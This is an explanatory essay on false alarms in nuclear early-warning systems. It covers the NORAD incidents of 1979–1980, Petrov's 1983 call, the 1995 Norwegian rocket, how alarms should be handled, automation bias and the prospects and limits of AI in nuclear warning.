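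Petrov was probably one of several safeguards. How much protection the others would have added depends on whether they had information of their own. If Petrov had reported an attack, a general who had only his report and the satellite warning would have had little reason to overrule them.

### When the object is real

A sensor can correctly detect an object that officers then mistake for a weapon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was actually part of an old rocket falling from orbit.

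The duty officer decided not to raise the alarm further because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom also mentions an alarm a few weeks earlier, when another radar had reported a track with high confidence. That track was accurate, but the object was falling space debris. The stated confidence was justified, but it applied only to the object's path, not to whether the object was a missile.

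On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of its troop training. Early in a missile's flight, a radar can only predict a range of possible landing points, called a fan. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Dual phenomenology, which checks satellite and radar data against each other, could not have exposed this false warning, because the launch was real and both would have detected it.

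The same difficulty arose in Russia on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. Its flight looked to Russian radar operators like that of an American Trident missile sent to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the device that connects the president to his top military advisers. Barrett and colleagues consider this roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference, the level American officers never reached, and rank Petrov's alarm one level lower.

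The evidence against an attack was that the rocket flew away from Russia and no other missiles followed. A second radar would only have confirmed that there was a rocket. Forden infers with fair confidence that Yeltsin's display showed no massive attack, from the fact that Russian satellites still had continuous coverage of the American missile fields.

Russian officers took a single rocket seriously because they could imagine an attack that began with one. If they had been right, applying Petrov's rule would have been dangerous. Whether a small number of missiles is implausible depends on the attacker's goal.

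Several misread events can also combine into a convincing pattern. Borning describes a case from 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The four reports came from different places and shared no error, but each made the others look more sinister.

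The five best-known missile warnings compare as follows:

| Warning | Did the pattern look like an attack? | Did separate sensors agree? | What exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Yes, a massive one | No infrared warning satellites were in regular operation yet | Khrushchev was in New York |
| Exercise data, November 1979 | Yes, in realistic detail | No | Satellite and radar data |
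| Failed chip, June 1980 | No, the numbers jumped and differed between command posts | No | The illogical pattern, the differences and the sensor data |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Only partly, as there were five missiles | No, but it was too early for radars to detect missiles from Montana | Petrov's judgement about the number, and his distrust of the satellites |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | It resembled the first step of one | Radar correctly detected a rocket, and satellites probably showed no wider attack | The rocket's path and the absence of other missiles |

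Checking the pattern was most useful against the failed chip, which altered numbers at random, but no use against the simulation, which people had designed to be realistic. Sensor data exposed both errors because both arose downstream of the sensors. In Petrov's case the satellites themselves were wrong, so he had to rely mostly on an argument about American strategy.

### What the record cannot measure

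All these warnings were false, so nobody can calculate from them how often the same checks would have dismissed a real attack. An officer who ignored every alarm would have been right each time, so we can't tell from these cases whether an officer was a good judge of warnings or simply never believed them.

The officers in June 1980 quickly recognised that the data were wrong, but Senators Hart and Goldwater observed an air of confusion afterwards, while people searched for the cause. The senators ask whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had preceded it. An illogical display is good evidence of a fault, but it does not rule out a simultaneous attack.

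The table also lists only five warnings. Even if each had carried a 45% chance of a mistaken launch, there would have been a 5% chance that all five ended peacefully. No one who has studied the incidents suggests a risk nearly that high, yet the outcomes alone can barely rule it out. Details of the incidents, such as how quickly officers in 1979 found that the display contradicted the sensors, are better evidence.

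Those details are unevenly documented. Memos and chronologies written within days or weeks cover the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, although many of the writers were responsible for the system they were describing. The account of the Soviet case depends heavily on what Petrov remembered years later. The Soviet Union apparently had its own accident with exercise data in the 1970s, but hardly anything about it is public.

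For their model of accidental nuclear war, Barrett and colleagues needed the probability that leaders would launch after a mistaken highest-level warning in calm times. The Norwegian rocket was the only case that seemed applicable. They started by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for that one peaceful outcome, which gave a range of probabilities that averages one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so for that situation they kept the starting assumption.

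## What happens after an alarm

In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines before anyone had determined that missile warnings from a faulty computer chip were false. People usually have to act on an alarm before they know its cause, and the action they choose determines how much harm a mistake does.

In nuclear warning, "alarm" can mean either the report of missiles or the monitor's signal that this report contradicts the sensors or makes no sense. The report is the output being checked, like a label from a vision system. If the monitor's alarm is false, officers will dismiss a real attack.

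### Four responses and their costs

The simplest response is to withhold the output. If the items on an invoice don't add up to the total, the company can hold the payment until someone has checked the invoice. A false alarm then delays the payment by a few days. Withholding is a much bigger problem when the user needs an answer immediately. For example, a car that discards its estimate of the distance ahead still has to steer and brake.

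The monitor can instead switch to a simpler system that engineers trust more, as Gopakumar and colleagues proposed when they sent doubtful plasma predictions to a conventional solver. A false alarm then produces a correct answer, but it uses up time that the neural network was meant to save. If the network is *s* times as fast as the solver and the monitor rejects a share *a* of its predictions, the two together are

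1 / (1/s + a)

times as fast as the solver alone. With a network a million times as fast and a monitor that rejects 10% of predictions, the gain is only about tenfold. A faster network would add almost nothing, but rejecting 1% instead of 10% would raise the gain to about a hundredfold.

Asking for separate evidence always takes time. It is worth doing only if the evidence can arrive while there is still time to act and does not depend on the same faulty part.

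Passing the case to a person brings in knowledge that nobody wrote into the monitor, such as Petrov's view of American strategy. But each false alarm takes attention away from other cases, and a person who has dealt with 99 false alarms may not look closely at the next alarm.

### Why a fallback needs a safe state

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm until someone deals with the fault. An unpaid invoice and a parked car are both in a safe state. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not, so its fallback system must be able to drive it to the roadside.

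An airliner has no safe state to fall back on until it lands. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the crash as a case in which people had control but did not understand how the automated systems would behave.

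A failure in the part of NORAD's computer system that handled communications could bring down the whole system. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), testimony to Congress by the head of its audit office, reports that NORAD solved this with backup equipment that bypassed the main computers. The backup could do less, but one such failure no longer stopped everything. The system was also vulnerable to power cuts. In the late 1970s, a power cut at NORAD's headquarters usually shut it down for five or six minutes, about a fifth of the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

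Waiting is the closest thing to a safe state for leaders who might order a retaliation, but it is safe only if enough of their forces would survive a real attack. By Podvig's account, the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, and it reportedly built a system called Perimeter to guarantee that it could. As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the General Staff, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, then give officers in a bunker the authority to launch.

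Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter was meant to reduce the pressure on leaders to launch on an ambiguous warning. That aim was sensible, but the fallback was dangerous because a false detection combined with a communications failure could have left the decision to a few officers who knew very little about what had happened. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was and whether it ever entered service.

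### Bomber crews and the June 1980 alarm

Missiles from submarines might have destroyed bombers on the ground within minutes, so SAC, which commanded the bombers, told its duty officers to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. On 3 June, a controller sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines, although NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. When the display cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board.

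Hart and Goldwater call this a prudent step, since senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before the bombers could attack. The crews could also reverse it easily. If the warning was false, the step wasted some fuel and sleep. It could have done more harm if Soviet officers had noticed the preparations and responded with their own. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked whether this could set off a chain reaction, and an unnamed US defence official would not promise that it couldn't.

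The threat assessment conference that closed the incident also triggered preparations to protect the command system, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Designers therefore need to plan how to stop a response as well as how to start it.

### What NORAD repaired

The main changes after June 1980 correspond closely to the four steps of a monitor:

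| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Test messages had the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles | Test messages reported only the condition of the line |
| Residual | Nothing confirmed that an outgoing message matched the data behind it | Programs traced each message through its preparation, and an error-detection code protected it |
| Threshold | NORAD could not see what it was sending to other command posts | A display showed the outgoing messages, and any message with a number of missiles set off an alarm at NORAD |
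| Response | SAC alerted its bombers on any indication of attack | Under most conditions, the duty officer first compared NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors |

Changing the message format took little effort. The new test messages had no field for the number of missiles, so the same fault could no longer turn a test message into a warning.

The error-detection code was a cyclic redundancy check, which works much like comparing remainders after division. Suppose the sender divides each message by 7 and attaches the remainder. The message 000 leaves a remainder of 0. If a chip changes the message to 200, the receiver gets a remainder of 4 instead of the attached 0. Real codes use binary arithmetic and longer remainders, so random errors rarely match by chance. But the code only checks whether a message has changed since the sender attached the remainder. The 1979 exercise data would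 have passed because they were already wrong when NORAD sent them.

In September 1980, NORAD opened a test facility with no physical or electrical connection to the live system, so staff could run simulations without any risk that simulated data would appear on a real display.

SAC's new comparison could show a discrepancy even when all the equipment was working. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts did not process data identically, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained. An officer might therefore have doubted a true warning because of such a discrepancy. By 1985, the repairs had cost more than $16 million, and NORAD was still reporting some false events.

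### When a known fault hides a real attack

Hart and Goldwater worry about a real attack that follows stray data, and any monitor can have the same problem. Once people know about a fault, they may use it to explain away the next strange report, even if it is true.

Some of that discounting is justified. NORAD's staff estimated that equipment failures sent out false information two or three times a year, or about once every 3,500 hours. The 3 June error recurred after 85 hours. Judging by that one interval, false reports had become about 40 times as frequent, so a missile count on NORAD's display was about 40 times weaker as evidence of an attack than before.

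Officers should still have trusted the sensors as much as before, because the failed chip could not affect a radar report that went directly to SAC. But busy officers may distrust all reports equally. Similarly, if a car's monitor is known to raise false alarms on wet roads, its operators may start to ignore every alarm in the rain, including one for a pedestrian the camera has missed.

To prevent this, one group can look for the fault while another keeps watching the sources the fault does not affect. Removing the faulty part also helps, because people can then no longer use it as an excuse. NORAD switched to its backup computer only after the second incident, so for three days it investigated the fault on equipment it was also using to watch for an attack. The separate test facility reduced the need to use the same equipment for both.

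Written procedures are another option. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful under the pressure of a real attack, but they questioned whether anyone could write one for every scenario. They also recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack is under way from the job of responding to it.

A coincidence can also cause the opposite mistake. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the false warnings could have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Satellites and radars would then have detected real launches, which officers might have taken as confirmation of the warnings.

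### Trusting alarms too much or too little

Research on automation has found that people sometimes follow a system that is wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*, and sometimes ignore one that is right.

Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments, including one that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Participants with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than those without one. They often missed problems that the aid did not flag, and they followed its advice even when they had reason from their training to think the aircraft might be in danger.

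The bigger concern with a plausibility check is that people may miss errors it doesn't flag, because they treat the absence of an alarm as proof that an output is correct. Suppose a reviewer working alone would find 60 of 100 errors, and a monitor flags 50 of them. If the reviewer examines the other outputs as carefully as before, they find another 30 errors, for a total of 80. If they look only at flagged outputs, the total is 50, which is 10 fewer than without the monitor.

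Trained operators can also trust automated systems too much. In 2003, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews had the final say on whether to fire, but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air by then, according to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026).

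Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but CNN's anonymous sources did not explain how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the error. The incident does show that an AI error can get past several people before anyone catches it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

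People can also start to trust an algorithm too little after seeing it make a single mistake. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in which people chose between a human's forecasts and an algorithm's. Many preferred the human even after watching the algorithm do better, and they lost confidence faster in an algorithm that made a mistake than in a human who did.

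Ignoring alarms can also be rational. If checking an alarm takes one minute and a missed error takes ten minutes to fix later, checking saves time only when more than one alarm in ten is real. Reducing the number of false alarms changes this calculation, while telling staff to be more vigilant doesn't.

The American response to false nuclear warnings weakened over time. In November 1979, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. In June 1980, no fighters took off, and the command aircraft only taxied into position. The nuclear security expert Bruce Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering any alert measures.

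This could reflect better checking or alarm fatigue. The June data were also much less convincing than the realistic exercise of 1979, which probably explains part of the difference. But after the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

Petrov's case shows how hard it is to find the right level of trust in an alarm. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that 12 satellites in the Soviet system had already failed and that Petrov had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. This experience gave him good reason to doubt the warning, but it could also have led him to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

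The wording of a warning can help. Petrov's screen showed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had only measured infrared light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a word such as "flash" would have described the measurement more accurately and reduced the risk of automation bias. But an officer would then need time to work out what the flash meant.

### AI in nuclear early warning

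The case for AI is that it could resolve ambiguous signals before they reach a commander. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes three uses:

- Software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile.
- AI could compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.
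- AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a fault.

The first of these is close to a plausibility check, and it might have helped with the falling rocket body that a radar reported as a missile in October 1979. Hart and Goldwater explain that American satellites already compared infrared signals in 1980, but other sources of heat could look similar, and the military kept the system sensitive to avoid missing a launch. AI may well distinguish the signals better, but designers would face the same choice of threshold.

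That choice depends on which mistake a government fears more. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worried mainly about false warnings, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a surprise attack on their nuclear forces. Two countries could therefore set the same AI system to raise very different numbers of false alarms.

The lack of real attacks is a more basic problem. Engineers have many recordings of missile tests, so they can train a model to recognise a launch. They have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack, so they can't train a model to recognise one or measure how many it would miss. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a learning system could at best report that something was outside the normal range. Years of operation could show that an AI system had reduced false alarms, but not that it would detect a real attack, since a system that dismissed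 every warning would also reduce false alarms.

Simulated attacks could fill the gap, but a model trained on them would learn their designers' assumptions. It would probably also have given the 1979 exercise data a very high score.

AI could also make warnings harder to question by combining the evidence before people see it. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss, according to Agahi. This could save time, but officers exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 partly by comparing NORAD's analysis with separate sensor data. If every command post received only one combined assessment, officers could no longer make that comparison, so the original data would have to remain available.

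The Soviet Union had a similar problem with VRYAN, a computer program meant to warn leaders when they would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues explain that intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted the leaders' fears. The program's results then strengthened those fears without adding independent evidence.

Governments have said more about who may launch nuclear weapons than about who may interpret a warning. In 2024, the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have authority to launch them. But according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have not formally committed to renouncing such uses. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a growing international consensus on human control, but says there are no agreed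 definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable.

Even a binding promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not prevent an AI system from giving them a false warning. The Arms Control Association proposes talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country because AI is entering nuclear weapons systems before the safeguards are ready.

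Some governments may also see an advantage in giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to intervene. Participants read randomly assigned versions of the threat. Responses from all three groups gave some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective if an automated system would carry it out, though the results were not fully consistent. Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not.
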